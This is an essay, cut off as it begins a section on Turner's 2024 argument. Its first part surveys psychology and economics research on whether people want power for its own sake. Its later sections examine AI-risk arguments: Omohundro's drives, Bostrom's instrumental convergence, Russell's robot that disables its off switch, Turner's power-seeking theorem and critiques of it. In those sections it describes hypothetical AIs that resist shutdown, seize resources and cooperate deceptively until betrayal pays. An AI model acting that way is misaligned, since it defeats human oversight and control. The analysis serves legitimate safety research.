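John Stuart Mill described the process in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He thought money was originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, because it is worth only what it will buy. Yet many people come to care more about having money than about spending it, and their desire to have it can keep growing as their desire for the things it buys fades. Mill thought this happens because people associate money so strongly with what it helps them get that they begin to desire it for itself.

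He thought that power and fame worked in much the same way, though both also seem to give some immediate pleasure. Their greatest natural attraction was still that they help people get other things. But because power helps with nearly every desire, the association could become so strong that some people would want power more than anything else.

Mill was defending the view that people desire only happiness as an end, so he said that for someone who wants power for itself, power had become part of happiness. This seems strained, since a politician can tell the difference between holding office and being happy, and may run again knowing that the job makes her miserable. But Mill's account of how she came to want office does not depend on this claim about happiness.

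The American psychologist Gordon Allport made the idea more general in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, much as a tree no longer depends on its seed. A man may first go to sea to earn a living and still long for the sea after becoming a rich banker. Allport also cited an experiment in which rats kept scratching their ears long after the irritation had healed. This is weak evidence, because a habit can persist without any desire behind it. Allport's theory also doesn't explain why some means become ends and others don't. For example, few people who have taken the same bus to work for thirty years want to keep riding it when they retire.

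If Mill and Allport are right, most people who seek power have mixed motives, and the mixture varies with their experiences. A person might come to want power as a final end, and keep wanting it after it has become useless, without being born with a drive for it. So if people in an experiment pay for useless power, that is evidence against a purely instrumental view, but it does not show that the desire is basic.

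### Scoring the need for power from stories

The psychologist David McClelland and his student David Winter thought that people could not report their own motives accurately, so they looked for signs of those motives in stories people made up. They showed people a few ambiguous pictures, such as a ship's captain talking to another man, and asked for a short story about each. Trained coders then counted signs of a concern with power, such as a character threatening or persuading someone, stirring up strong feelings in other people, or worrying about his reputation. Unrequested help also counted, which fits Nietzsche's view that helping others can be a way of exercising power over them.

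Winter developed the scoring system in *The Power Motive* (1973) by showing some people a film of President Kennedy's inauguration to arouse their interest in power, then comparing their stories with stories from others who had not seen it. The system includes the themes that were more common in the stories from people who had seen the film.

The scores predict some behaviour. Winter found that students with high scores were more likely to hold office in student organisations and to own things that brought prestige. McClelland and Richard Boyatzis followed managers at the telephone company AT&T for sixteen years. Among those in non-technical jobs, the managers who rose furthest tended to combine a fairly high need for power with self-restraint and little need to be liked. Winter also scored the inaugural addresses of American presidents and found more power imagery in the speeches of those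 who later took the country to war, although speechwriters may have supplied some of it.

Trained coders usually agree closely on how to score a given story. But one person's stories about different pictures often receive quite different scores, and scores can change a good deal when the person retakes the test. Part of the change between tests may come from people trying to be original the second time. Winter and Abigail Stewart found that scores were more stable when they told people not to worry about repeating themselves. The method is therefore better suited to comparing groups than to judging one person.

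A more basic difficulty is that the scores measure how readily someone thinks about power, which people do for many reasons. Someone who lives among dangerous neighbours, as Hobbes's restless people do, would probably write stories full of threats and reputations. A reformer who needed votes to pass a law might write about persuasion. McClelland believed that people with high scores enjoyed having an effect on others, and some surely do, but the same score could come from someone who would gladly give up power once she was safe or had passed her law.

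Questionnaires have the same problem. In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) gave participants a power-motive questionnaire based on McClelland's work and measured how much they would pay for power that was no use to them. The people who paid scored somewhat higher on the questionnaire, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance after controlling for personality, country, age and income. Gomez-Martinez and Herz suggest that the questionnaire mixes wanting power for itself with wanting what it brings, such as status. Their result doesn't show how well the motives in people's stories would predict paying for power, because those motives usually have little relation to questionnaire answers.

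### White's motive of competence

Robert White, another American psychologist, argued for a basic motive close to power in the sense of capacity. In *Motivation Reconsidered* (1959), he criticised theories that traced all behaviour to a few bodily needs, such as hunger, or to Freud's instincts. Animals and children do a great deal when no such need is pressing. Monkeys repeatedly take mechanical puzzles apart without any reward, and infants drop, shake and bang whatever they can reach. White proposed that they enjoy having an effect on their surroundings. He called this motive "effectance" and its usual long-term result "competence", the ability to deal effectively with one's environment.

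White thought that the motive evolved because competence is useful, but that a baby banging a spoon has no such purpose in mind. If he was right, many people want at least one kind of power for its own sake from a very early age, before they could have learned how useful it is. Mill's account would require them to learn that first. The evidence is only suggestive, since a baby may like the noise more than having made it.

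The motive White described is also much milder than Nietzsche's will to power. It is active mainly when an animal is not hungry, frightened or in pain, and White treated it as one motive among several. It does not require a rival or a subordinate, since a child can gain competence by learning to stack blocks without making anyone else worse off.

### Paying to keep control

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tried to measure how much people value making a decision, apart from what they earn by it. In their experiment, a "principal" could choose a project that affected both her own pay and that of another participant, the "agent", or she could let the agent choose. Whoever chose the project also decided how much effort to put into it, and more effort made success more likely. Each principal stated how much effort the agent would have to promise before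 she would hand over the decision.

At that level of effort, she should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up. Each option amounted to a lottery with set chances of set payments. Later in the experiment, the researchers asked her to value the two lotteries with no decision attached. If she had cared only about the payments, she would have valued them equally. On average, principals valued the lottery from giving up control about 17% more, so they had evidently required extra money before they would let someone else decide.

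Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a simpler task. Participants could bet on answering a quiz question correctly themselves, or on a partner answering a different question correctly. They also estimated how likely each of them was to succeed. Given these estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had wanted only to earn as much as possible. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

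If people reported their beliefs honestly, overconfidence cannot explain this gap, because the comparison uses each person's own estimates. Overconfidence does explain part of a larger gap. An earlier version of *The Control Premium* compared participants with hypothetical people who had accurate beliefs and wanted only money. Real participants were 20% more likely to bet on themselves, and the desire for control was the only possible explanation for 34% of that difference.

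Neither experiment shows that people like having power over others. A person who bets on herself controls only her own earnings. The principals in the other experiment kept control of their own pay, gained control of someone else's and avoided being subject to that person's decision. Bartling and his co-authors acknowledged that they could not tell which of these the principals valued.

Some evidence suggests that people mainly value not being subject to others. Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel designed an experiment to separate the possible reasons for wanting to decide. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes their participants as averse to interference, because they preferred that other people not affect their pay. It also mentions research in which people refused to use an algorithm that predicted much better than they did, unless they could slightly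 influence the result. These people gave up accuracy to have some influence on the decision, even though the experiment gave them nobody to dominate.

Joris Lammers and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (2016), a set of nine studies. They distinguished between feeling that a position gives you influence over others and feeling that it frees you from theirs. People who associated power with independence wanted more power, while those who associated it with influence did not. Gaining independence reduced people's desire for power, but gaining influence did not. This suggests that much apparent ambition is a wish to have no boss. For people with that wish, power over others would be a means to independence, and a job with no subordinates and no supervisor might suit them better than a promotion.

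### Paying for power over other people

An experiment on whether anyone wants power over others for its own sake has to distinguish that desire from a desire for independence, and from generosity and spite. For example, someone may pay to decide a stranger's earnings because she wants the stranger to have more money, in which case she wants the power only as a means.

#### The Power Game

Pikulina and Tergiman (2017), in *Preferences for Power*, solved this problem by offering people the same payments twice. In the first part of their Power Game, a participant could accept $12.30 for herself and $12.30 for an anonymous partner, or take a slightly different sum for herself and choose any amount from $0 to $16.30 for her partner. Depending on the round, choosing cost her as much as $2 or earned her an extra 25 cents.

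Suppose a participant paid $1 and gave her partner $15. In the second part, she chose between two fixed outcomes, either $12.30 for each of them or $11.30 for her and $15 for her partner. If she had paid because she wanted her partner to have $15, she should have been willing to give up $1 again. If she took the equal split instead, she had paid for the act of choosing.

About 28% of participants behaved as if they wanted only the power to choose for their partners. They gave up more than a tenth of their possible earnings to have it, but gave up nothing to get the same results when there was no choice to make. Including people who also cared about their partner's earnings, about 36% valued power, while 47% took the most money for themselves.

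The two groups also used their power differently. Of the participants who cared about how much others earned, 93.8% always gave the maximum. Those who wanted only power gave amounts from almost the whole range, and the same person often gave a lot in one round and little in another. They seem to have wanted to decide what happened to their partners without having a strong view about what that should be, and they do not seem to have been especially cruel.

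A sceptic might say that these people were bored and paid for something to do. Three variations help to answer this:

- *A charity as partner.* When participants could choose how much a charity received, almost none of them paid only for the power to choose. The choice was just as interesting as before, so boredom should have had the same effect.
- *A random result.* When participants could pay only to have a computer pick their partner's earnings at random, the interest in power again almost disappeared.
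- *No generous options.* When the most they could give was $12.30, about as many people wanted power as before, but they would pay less for it.

The second variation may explain why some earlier researchers had found no desire for power itself. According to Pikulina and Tergiman, people would not pay for a mere chance of affecting someone else's earnings in studies by Neri and Rommeswinkel and by Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2017, *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*). People who like power seem to want to determine what happens and to get little from making it less predictable.

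#### Buying options and leaving them unused

Moira Gidseg, an economist at the University of Arizona, ran a follow-up in which 193 undergraduates decided how much power to buy (*The Allures of Power*, 2025). Each student began with $12.30 and could spend up to $2. Students who spent more could choose their partner's earnings from a wider range.

In one round, for example, each dollar a student spent let her raise or lower her partner's earnings by up to $2. If she spent $1 and then raised them by only $1, she had wasted 50 cents, because spending 50 cents would have been enough. Gidseg found that students often bought more power than they used. They did this as much in later rounds as in earlier ones, so they were probably not just confused by the rules. Preferences about the partner's earnings can't easily explain the waste, and the students seem to have liked having options they did not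 take.

The students also played a version in which they could change only their partner's points, which had no value. Many spent as much on this as on power over money. Gidseg takes this as further evidence that they valued power in itself. But being able to change a worthless number on a stranger's screen gives a person hardly any power over that stranger, so the students may have been paying for something else. They may have liked making choices of any kind, or assumed that the experimenter wanted them to use the buttons.

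The charity result counts against the idea that people simply like choosing, because people there could pay to choose and mostly did not. Perhaps the points mattered because they belonged to a person. An experimenter could test this by selling power over points that belonged to nobody.

Gidseg sorted the students by what they did with power over money. About 28% only raised their partner's earnings, 10% only lowered them, and 37% did both at different times. The remaining 24% bought power once or not at all. Even the students who only raised earnings were willing to pay about as much for power over points as for power over money, so their kindness doesn't show that they wanted power in order to help. The students who only lowered earnings cared more about results, at least when they played for money first, since they then bought much less power over points.

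Being seen to have power made no detectable difference. Some students knew their partner would receive a full account of what they had done, and others knew the partner would learn only that somebody had influenced the payment. Both groups bought similar amounts, so a wish for recognition probably doesn't explain these results, though recognition from neighbours may be more tempting than recognition from one anonymous student. It also made no difference whether students were certain that their decision would count or thought there was only an even chance that it would.

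#### A test in six countries

Gomez-Martinez and Herz ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,800 online participants, 300 each from the United States, Britain, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Mexico. Participants decided how much money two strangers would receive, and their own pay did not depend on which division they chose.

The researchers first looked for two ways of dividing points between two strangers that a participant thought equally good. One division always gave both strangers 2,000 points. The other gave one stranger 3,000 points and the other stranger an amount that the researchers adjusted over ten rounds until the participant had no preference. They found such a pair for 1,514 people.

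Each participant then saw the same two divisions again, with two new strangers, and could either choose a division herself or let someone else choose. Since she considered the divisions equally good, it should not have mattered to her who decided. The researchers varied the price of deciding, and sometimes offered her a bonus for it, to measure how much she valued making the choice.

Of these 1,514 people, 41.4% would pay to decide, 39.8% put no value on it either way, and 18.8% would pay to avoid it. Those who wanted to decide would give up an average of 8.2% of their 2,000 points, or about 14 pence, since the 2,000 points were worth about £1.67. The average across all participants was 2.5%.

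People sometimes choose inconsistently, and this could inflate the share who appear to want power. If every negative price were a mistake, and mistakes were equally common in both directions, then about 19 of the 41 percentage points would also be mistakes, leaving about 23% of people. That estimate is probably too low, because some people do dislike deciding what strangers get. When the researchers repeated the analysis with just the 1,005 people whose first-stage choices were perfectly consistent, the average price fell only slightly, from 49.9 points to 43.9.

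This experiment rules out the wish for independence as an explanation more completely than the earlier experiments on decision rights did, because nobody made any decision about the participant's own pay. Lammers and colleagues may be right that independence is the stronger motive in ordinary life, but it cannot be the only one.

The results also bear on Mill's theory that people learn to want power because it has been useful to them. Older people have had longer to learn this, and older participants did pay more, by a little over one point for each year of age. But people with higher incomes, who have presumably also had more experience of getting their way, paid, if anything, slightly less. Average prices also differed between countries, and Mexicans paid more than three times as much as Americans. These results don't show that the desire is learned, but such large differences by age and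 country are consistent with Mill's and Allport's theories.

People who paid more for power cared less about equality when they divided money between strangers. They also viewed army rule and strong leaders who ignore parliament more favourably. If such people also seek office more often, politicians may want power for itself more than the public does. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not follow anyone into politics.

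### How common and how basic the desire is

These experiments are hard to compare directly because turning down power had different consequences in each.

| Study | What happens if the person declines power | Whose pay is at stake | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and colleagues | The other participant decides | Both people's | Giving up control had to be worth about 17% more |
| Owens and colleagues | The partner's answer decides | Her own | People gave up 8–15% of expected earnings |
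| Pikulina and Tergiman | Nobody decides; both get $12.30 | The partner's | About 36% valued power |
| Gidseg | Nobody decides; both get $12.30 | The partner's | About three-quarters bought power more than once, not all for itself |
| Gomez-Martinez and Herz | Another participant decides | Two strangers' | 41.4% paid to decide |

The two experiments that best isolate power over others suggest that roughly a fifth to two-fifths of people want it for its own sake, at least a little. Those who do will typically give up around a tenth of a small sum for it. Gomez-Martinez and Herz think their figure is a lower bound, because they measured such a narrow kind of power. That seems plausible, since deciding how two anonymous people split a few pounds involves much less power than running a company. But giving up 14 pence is also easy, and some of these people might lose interest if power cost them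 a month's salary.

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely remove the other benefits of power, so they can explain the same events by a desire for power itself or for what it brings. Hans Morgenthau, in *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (1946), traced conflict between states partly to a human lust for power, which he thought had no natural limit. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states compete because no government stands above them to protect them. He thought they mainly want security, and would be foolish to seek more power when it would only unite other states against them. Both men drew on much the same history, including the rivalries of the European great powers. Few states in that history were safe and knew it, so it provides little evidence of what a state would do if power were no longer useful. Even a clear case of needless conquest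 might be better evidence about one ruler than about states in general.

None of these studies supports the claim that a desire for power lies behind everything people do. In the six-country experiment, nearly three-fifths of participants would pay nothing for power over others, and almost one in five would pay to get rid of it. A defender of Nietzsche could say that these people satisfy the same drive perhaps by controlling their own lives or getting better at their work. The experiments on control and White's observations give this reply some support. But liking to run one's own life, enjoying a puzzle and wanting to decide what strangers earn may well be three separate desires. People also lost interest when their partner was a charity, which suggests that at least some of them do not want just any kind of power.

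The experiments also barely test Reginster's reading, because the participants' partners could not resist by arguing, bargaining or refusing the money. Someone who wanted to overcome resistance would have found little to enjoy in such power and might have kept the $12.30.

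## Why arguments about AI risk treat power as a means

Some people will give up a little for power that is of no use to them. The best-known arguments that AI could be dangerous instead start with an AI that has a goal other than power, often a trivial one, and conclude that it would still have a reason to gather power, even if it did not value power for itself. Hobbes reasoned about people in much the same way.

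### From a harmless goal to power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. In a lecture on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that a robot that cares only about chess would act like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". If somebody switches the robot off, it will play no more games, so it has a reason to stop them. Better software would improve its play from then on, so it has a reason to rewrite its own code. But a careless change could leave it with a different goal, so it also has a reason to protect the one it has. More computers and energy would help too, and its goal gives it no reason to care who owns them.

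The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final end, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, so nobody should assume that a very intelligent machine would be wise or kind. Its builders could still predict some of its behaviour, because some things are useful for nearly every end. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. He listed five such things: survival, keeping one's final ends unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Most of these are forms of power, in the sense of capacity, or ways of getting it.

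An AI with a modest goal may still have a reason to seek power. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check and recheck that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but an AI that maximises its chance of success would keep checking as long as this had no downside and nothing else would raise that chance more.

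The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI has a final end that it could still advance in the future.
2. Surviving, holding resources and being free to act would help with most such ends.
3. A capable AI will recognise this.
4. It will therefore pursue these things, unless the costs or its other ends give it a stronger reason not to.
5. People own resources that it could use, and they may try to switch it off or change it, so its pursuit of these things can bring it into conflict with them.

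None of these steps mentions a desire for power. Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, particularly how often the exception applies.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made this reasoning part of a longer argument in a 2021 report. He held that it would become possible by 2070 to build powerful AI agents, that developers would have strong incentives to do so, and that agents with the intended goals would be much harder to build than flawed ones that still looked worth using. Some of the flawed agents would then seek power over people because it would help them achieve their goals, and this power-seeking could grow until humanity had permanently lost control.

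Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a more confident conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the book's online supplement, they observe that drivers have many destinations but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel. They expect a superintelligent AI to have many strange ends and no particular wish to harm anybody. They think it would still want to stop people from switching it off, or from building a rival that might claim a share of the universe's resources. They add that it might want to become larger or smarter for its own sake, but their argument does not depend on this, because they think it would seek more powerful computers in any case.

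### Omohundro's drives and Nietzsche's

By a "basic AI drive," Omohundro means a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. His chess robot collects computers because doing so serves its goal of playing chess, and this tendency is basic only in the sense that nearly any other goal would also have produced it. Nietzsche's will to power is basic in a stronger sense, because he uses it to explain other motives and does not derive it from any further goal.

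Nietzsche treated survival as a by-product of striving for power, while Omohundro's robot both protects itself and gathers resources so that it can play chess.

Suppose the robot has one last game to play and already has all the computing power it can use. On Omohundro's account, it has no reason to acquire more. A robot with a Nietzschean drive would keep looking for something to master. The two robots might also choose different opponents. If the first robot's goal is to win as many games as possible, it should look for the weakest players it can find, while a robot with the will to power that Reginster describes would look for players who are hard to beat.

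Another reason Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" is that it suggests a felt pull that willpower can sometimes resist, while an instrumental goal need not feel like anything. He points out that most people have good reason to fill out their tax returns, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

### The objection that machines did not evolve

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. In their view, intelligence does not produce that wish any more than horns do. People expect the two to go together because intelligence helped our primate ancestors to win dominance and reproduce. Male and female elephants are both highly intelligent, but the males often fight for dominance while the females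 live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct. AI systems have not been through that process, so Zador and LeCun expected them to serve whatever goals people set. The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly objected that being clever enough to reach a goal is different from having any particular goal.

Omohundro and Bostrom could accept nearly all of this. Bostrom opens his paper by warning against attributing human motives to AI, and says an AI might place no final value on its own survival. Zador and LeCun have a good objection to the idea, common in science fiction, that any sufficiently clever machine would want to rule, but the argument that power is useful as a means doesn't rely on that idea.

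The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in an online debate with LeCun. In his example, which *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. However small the chance that the person will switch it off, the robot's best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the robot had "no built-in survival instinct, nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

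The example proves that an agent can have a reason to stop people from switching it off without any evolved wish to live or to dominate, but not that the reason is strong. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 to the robot and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch it off on the way. Pressing the button then raises the expected value of the errand from 9.9 to 10. If the robot also subtracted more than 0.1 for disabling a person, it would not press the button.

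The penalty would have to be much higher if Russell's robot had more to lose. If its job was to fetch coffee every morning for ten years, about 3,650 cups, then a 1% chance of being switched off for good at the start would mean an expected loss of 36.5 cups. Its designers could set a higher penalty, but they would have to anticipate what the robot might do to people and how much it might gain. The robot is dangerous because fetching coffee is its only goal, so the example can't show how likely anyone is to build one like it.

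The philosopher Maarten Boudry has a different objection to the argument. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that evolved creatures carry their goals from one situation to the next, while the goals of digital systems are narrow, short-sighted and dependent on context. *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay on the Human Progress website, adds that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control. A robot that wanted to fetch coffee only while its owner wanted it to would have no reason to disable the owner.

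If AI systems reliably had such goals, the argument would fail at its first step, because none of their goals would give them a reason to carry on against their owners' wishes. But whether they will have such goals depends on how people design them, and the fact that AI did not evolve does not settle this. Developers have commercial reasons to build agents that pursue a goal over long periods and work around obstacles. They may also find it hard to make an agent's goals conditional in exactly the right way.

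### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, discussed the exchange in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He found a good deal of confusion in it, and often agreed with Russell but thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave what they described as the first formal theory of when ideal agents tend to seek power. Later theorists extended the result, and it is still the main target of the argument's critics.

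The agent moves among a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives as a reward whenever it is in that state. The agent always follows the plan with the highest total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ (a number between 0 and 1), a reward two steps away by γ², and so on.

Turner and colleagues wanted to measure how well placed an agent is to achieve a wide range of goals. They therefore took many possible reward functions and averaged how well the agent could do under each of them from a given state s:

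Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can get from s onwards under a particular reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front converts a total over all future steps into a typical reward per step, which keeps the measure finite for very patient agents.

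#### Two doors

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The first opens onto a landing with one exit, which leads to outcome A. The second opens onto a landing with three exits, which lead to outcomes B, C and D. Once the agent reaches an outcome, it stays there. The landings are worth nothing, and each outcome has a reward drawn independently at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

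If A's reward is *a*, the agent on the first landing can expect γ*a* + γ²*a* + γ³*a* + …, which adds up to γ*a*/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves *a*. The average of *a* over all the reward functions is 1/2, so the first landing has a power of 1/2.

On the second landing, the agent can pick the best of three rewards. The chance that all three are below some number *x* is *x*³, so the highest averages 3/4, and that average is the landing's power. In general, a choice among *n* such outcomes has a power of *n*/(*n* + 1).

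The first door leads to outcome A, and the second leads to B, C and D. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best, three-quarters of the reward functions make the second door the better choice, although none of them rewards power. An agent that opens the second door to reach C has no use for B and D, so closing the exits to them would not matter to it. The tendency towards power appears only when we consider many possible agents, or one agent whose goal we do not know.

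The share of three-quarters does not depend on drawing the rewards uniformly. Any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and the highest reward is behind the second door in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues used the word "most" in this sense. They proved that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second, provided the agent cannot reach either set of options in some other way.

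#### Shutdown and the limits of the result

Shutdown leaves an agent with only one outcome, because it can do nothing else afterwards. Turner and colleagues proved that agents that maximize their average reward over the long run tend to avoid such states. They illustrated this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. Under most reward functions, the player does best by not dying immediately, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real score.

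This is a precise version of Russell's point, and it covers far more goals than fetching coffee. But power in the theorem can be very mild. A robot that avoids breaking a vase counts as seeking power because it keeps its options open. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They wrote that they did not yet understand when seeking power would disempower other agents. Their proofs concern agents that act perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. They acknowledged that designers try to choose good reward functions, so a real AI's goal is not a random draw. Turner has since argued that AI systems might come to want power as an end, which is a different claim from the theorem's.

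### Whether options can be ranked by power

The philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how far the argument still works if we assume much less about the agent and its surroundings. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he describes a position by the lotteries it makes available, where a lottery gives every possible final outcome a probability. A prisoner who can only sit and wait has one lottery, while a free person can choose among many. Tarsney then compares positions in four ways:

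- *Inclusion.* The better position offers every lottery that the other does, and at least one more. An agent with randomly chosen ends is more likely to choose it than the other.
- *Interiority.* The better position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. Practically any agent that cares what happens will choose it.
- *Permuted inclusion.* The better position offers everything that the other does and more, but only after we swap the names of some outcomes. A random agent is at least as likely to choose it, but may be no more likely.
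- *Permuted interiority.* The better position extends the range in every direction after such a swap. A random agent is more likely to choose it, though some will not.

In the first comparison, survival usually ranks above destruction. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, and a surviving agent could usually produce the same result by doing nothing.

Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, objects that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, its usefulness is uninteresting because it follows from the definition. Tarsney answers that his own results are simple but still informative. If a position is better by interiority, any agent that cares what happens will accept at least a small risk of something worse to reach it. This is a prediction about behaviour, though he grants that real choices rarely offer more of everything, since most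 actions rule out something another action would have allowed.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what an agent with unknown ends is more likely to choose, which is what the argument needs it to do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have one of two powers. A veto lets it rule out one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, and the other three each have a chance of 1/6.

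An easy-to-please agent values three of the four outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. A hard-to-please agent values only one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. The table shows the expected value of each power to each agent.

| Power | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Veto one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Boost one outcome | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The first agent prefers the veto and the second prefers the boost. To predict which one an unknown agent will choose, we would need to know roughly what kind of ends it is likely to have, and the argument was supposed to work without that knowledge. This seriously limits the argument, because many real choices are like this one. A politician, for example, might have to choose between a seat on a committee that can block laws and a job writing them.

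The difficulty shrinks as the available power approaches the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with that much power can have both the veto and the boost, so no agent of the kind Tarsney considers would prefer to have less, setting aside what it would take to get it. He therefore thinks we can predict more from the argument about an AI that has a good chance of overwhelming everyone else than about one that has to live among many rivals of similar strength. For the second AI, seeking power might be dangerous and mean giving up other things it wanted.

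One agent's power in this sense need not reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another proposed, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises only when agents want different things and will not give way. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would happen between humans and a superintelligent AI, but that does not follow from the usefulness of power alone.

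### Between useful and pursued

Even if power would help an AI, it does not follow that the AI will seek it. The philosopher David Thorstad finds this gap in Bostrom's statement of his thesis. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue it. He adds that arguments for catastrophe need the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

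Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Similarly, an AI might recognize that controlling the world's computers would help it cure cancer, but decline to take control because it cares about the people who use them.

A defender of the argument can answer that it concerns AI systems with the wrong goals, which may not have such scruples. Thorstad replies that a goal can be wrong without being dangerous. An AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would have a flawed goal, but it would be very unlikely to conquer the world because of it. The argument works only if the AI gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that it outweighs that harm.

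Russell imagined a machine that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours to speed up its experiments. Thorstad doubts that developers will produce such an AI. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that AI systems need not interpret instructions as crudely as Russell's machine. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do during a long task with a real reward, so tests that give systems a chance to gain power are more informative.

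Thorstad also argues that Turner's theorem cannot close the gap. The agent in the theorem might want to use its power to help humanity. Moreover, the theorem involves counting the goals an agent could have had, but an agent acts only on the goal it has. Thorstad gives the example that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on the two outcomes would make him a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one, because his upbringing favoured helping. An AI's training may likewise favour some goals over others.

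The count also depends on how we divide the world into outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the example of the two doors, we could replace outcome A with ten kinds of sheep-counting, each with its own random reward. The first door would then lead to the best outcome ten times out of thirteen, so most agents would choose it.

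We need to know which differences an agent cares about before we can count its options, and an AI might draw those distinctions where people would not. So we can't count the ten states as one just because no sensible agent would care which kind of sheep it counted. This seems to be the strongest objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It doesn't affect Russell's simpler reasoning, because his robot has a known goal and the button helps with it.

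Thorstad's criticisms show that the argument is incomplete, not that its conclusion is false. Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell give a good reason to expect that an AI which cares about only one thing would take power if it could and if doing so served that goal. They do not show how many AI systems will be like that. To find out, we would need evidence about how training affects an AI's goals, which no argument about goals in general can provide.

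### When power stops being useful

If an AI wants power only as a means, it should lose interest when gaining power means giving up too much of what it wants the power for. Suppose an agent chooses between a door that leads to one outcome and a second door that lets it pick from three, and its reward for each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The second door is the better choice for 75% of such agents. If using that door subtracts 0.25 from the reward, the share falls to about 50%, and if it subtracts 0.5, to about 27%. The share falls because these agents value the extra options only for the reward they bring, and for more of them that gain no longer makes up for the lost reward.

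Power may also have no further use. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An AI could have a similar reason to give up abilities that took a lot of resources to maintain, for instance if it had access to reliable expert advice. Bostrom also thinks that an AI that arrived after competitors had taken the available resources might find nothing worth acquiring.

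If an AI seeks power only as a means, developers could make it safer by giving it tasks that end soon, limiting what it would gain from extra resources, or ensuring that seizing them would set back its goals. They could also try to train it to dislike seeking power, so that it would refuse even when power was useful. Tarsney allows that an agent might have such an aversion, but the argument that power is a useful means doesn't imply that it will.

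Removing an AI's desire for power would not be enough to make it safe. Russell's coffee-fetching robot has no such desire, but it still disables its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it has been switched off. If its developers checked it for a desire for power, they would find only the goal of fetching coffee, and they might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

An AI's good behaviour could mislead people. Bostrom describes an AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and cooperates with people because that is the best way to get more digits. If it later expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, its behaviour would change at once, even though its goal had stayed the same.

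## Evidence on whether AI systems could want power as an end

Developers train an AI by strengthening whatever led to good results, rather than by writing its goals into it directly. Some of what they strengthen may be useful only as a means. If an AI gains money or computing power thousands of times to finish its tasks, it may come to seek them even when it has no task.

### Turner's argument from training

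Alexander Turner, whose 2021 theorem concerns agents that need not value power in itself, later argued that training could produce agents that do. He set out six premises in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* (2024), which he published under the name TurnTrout:

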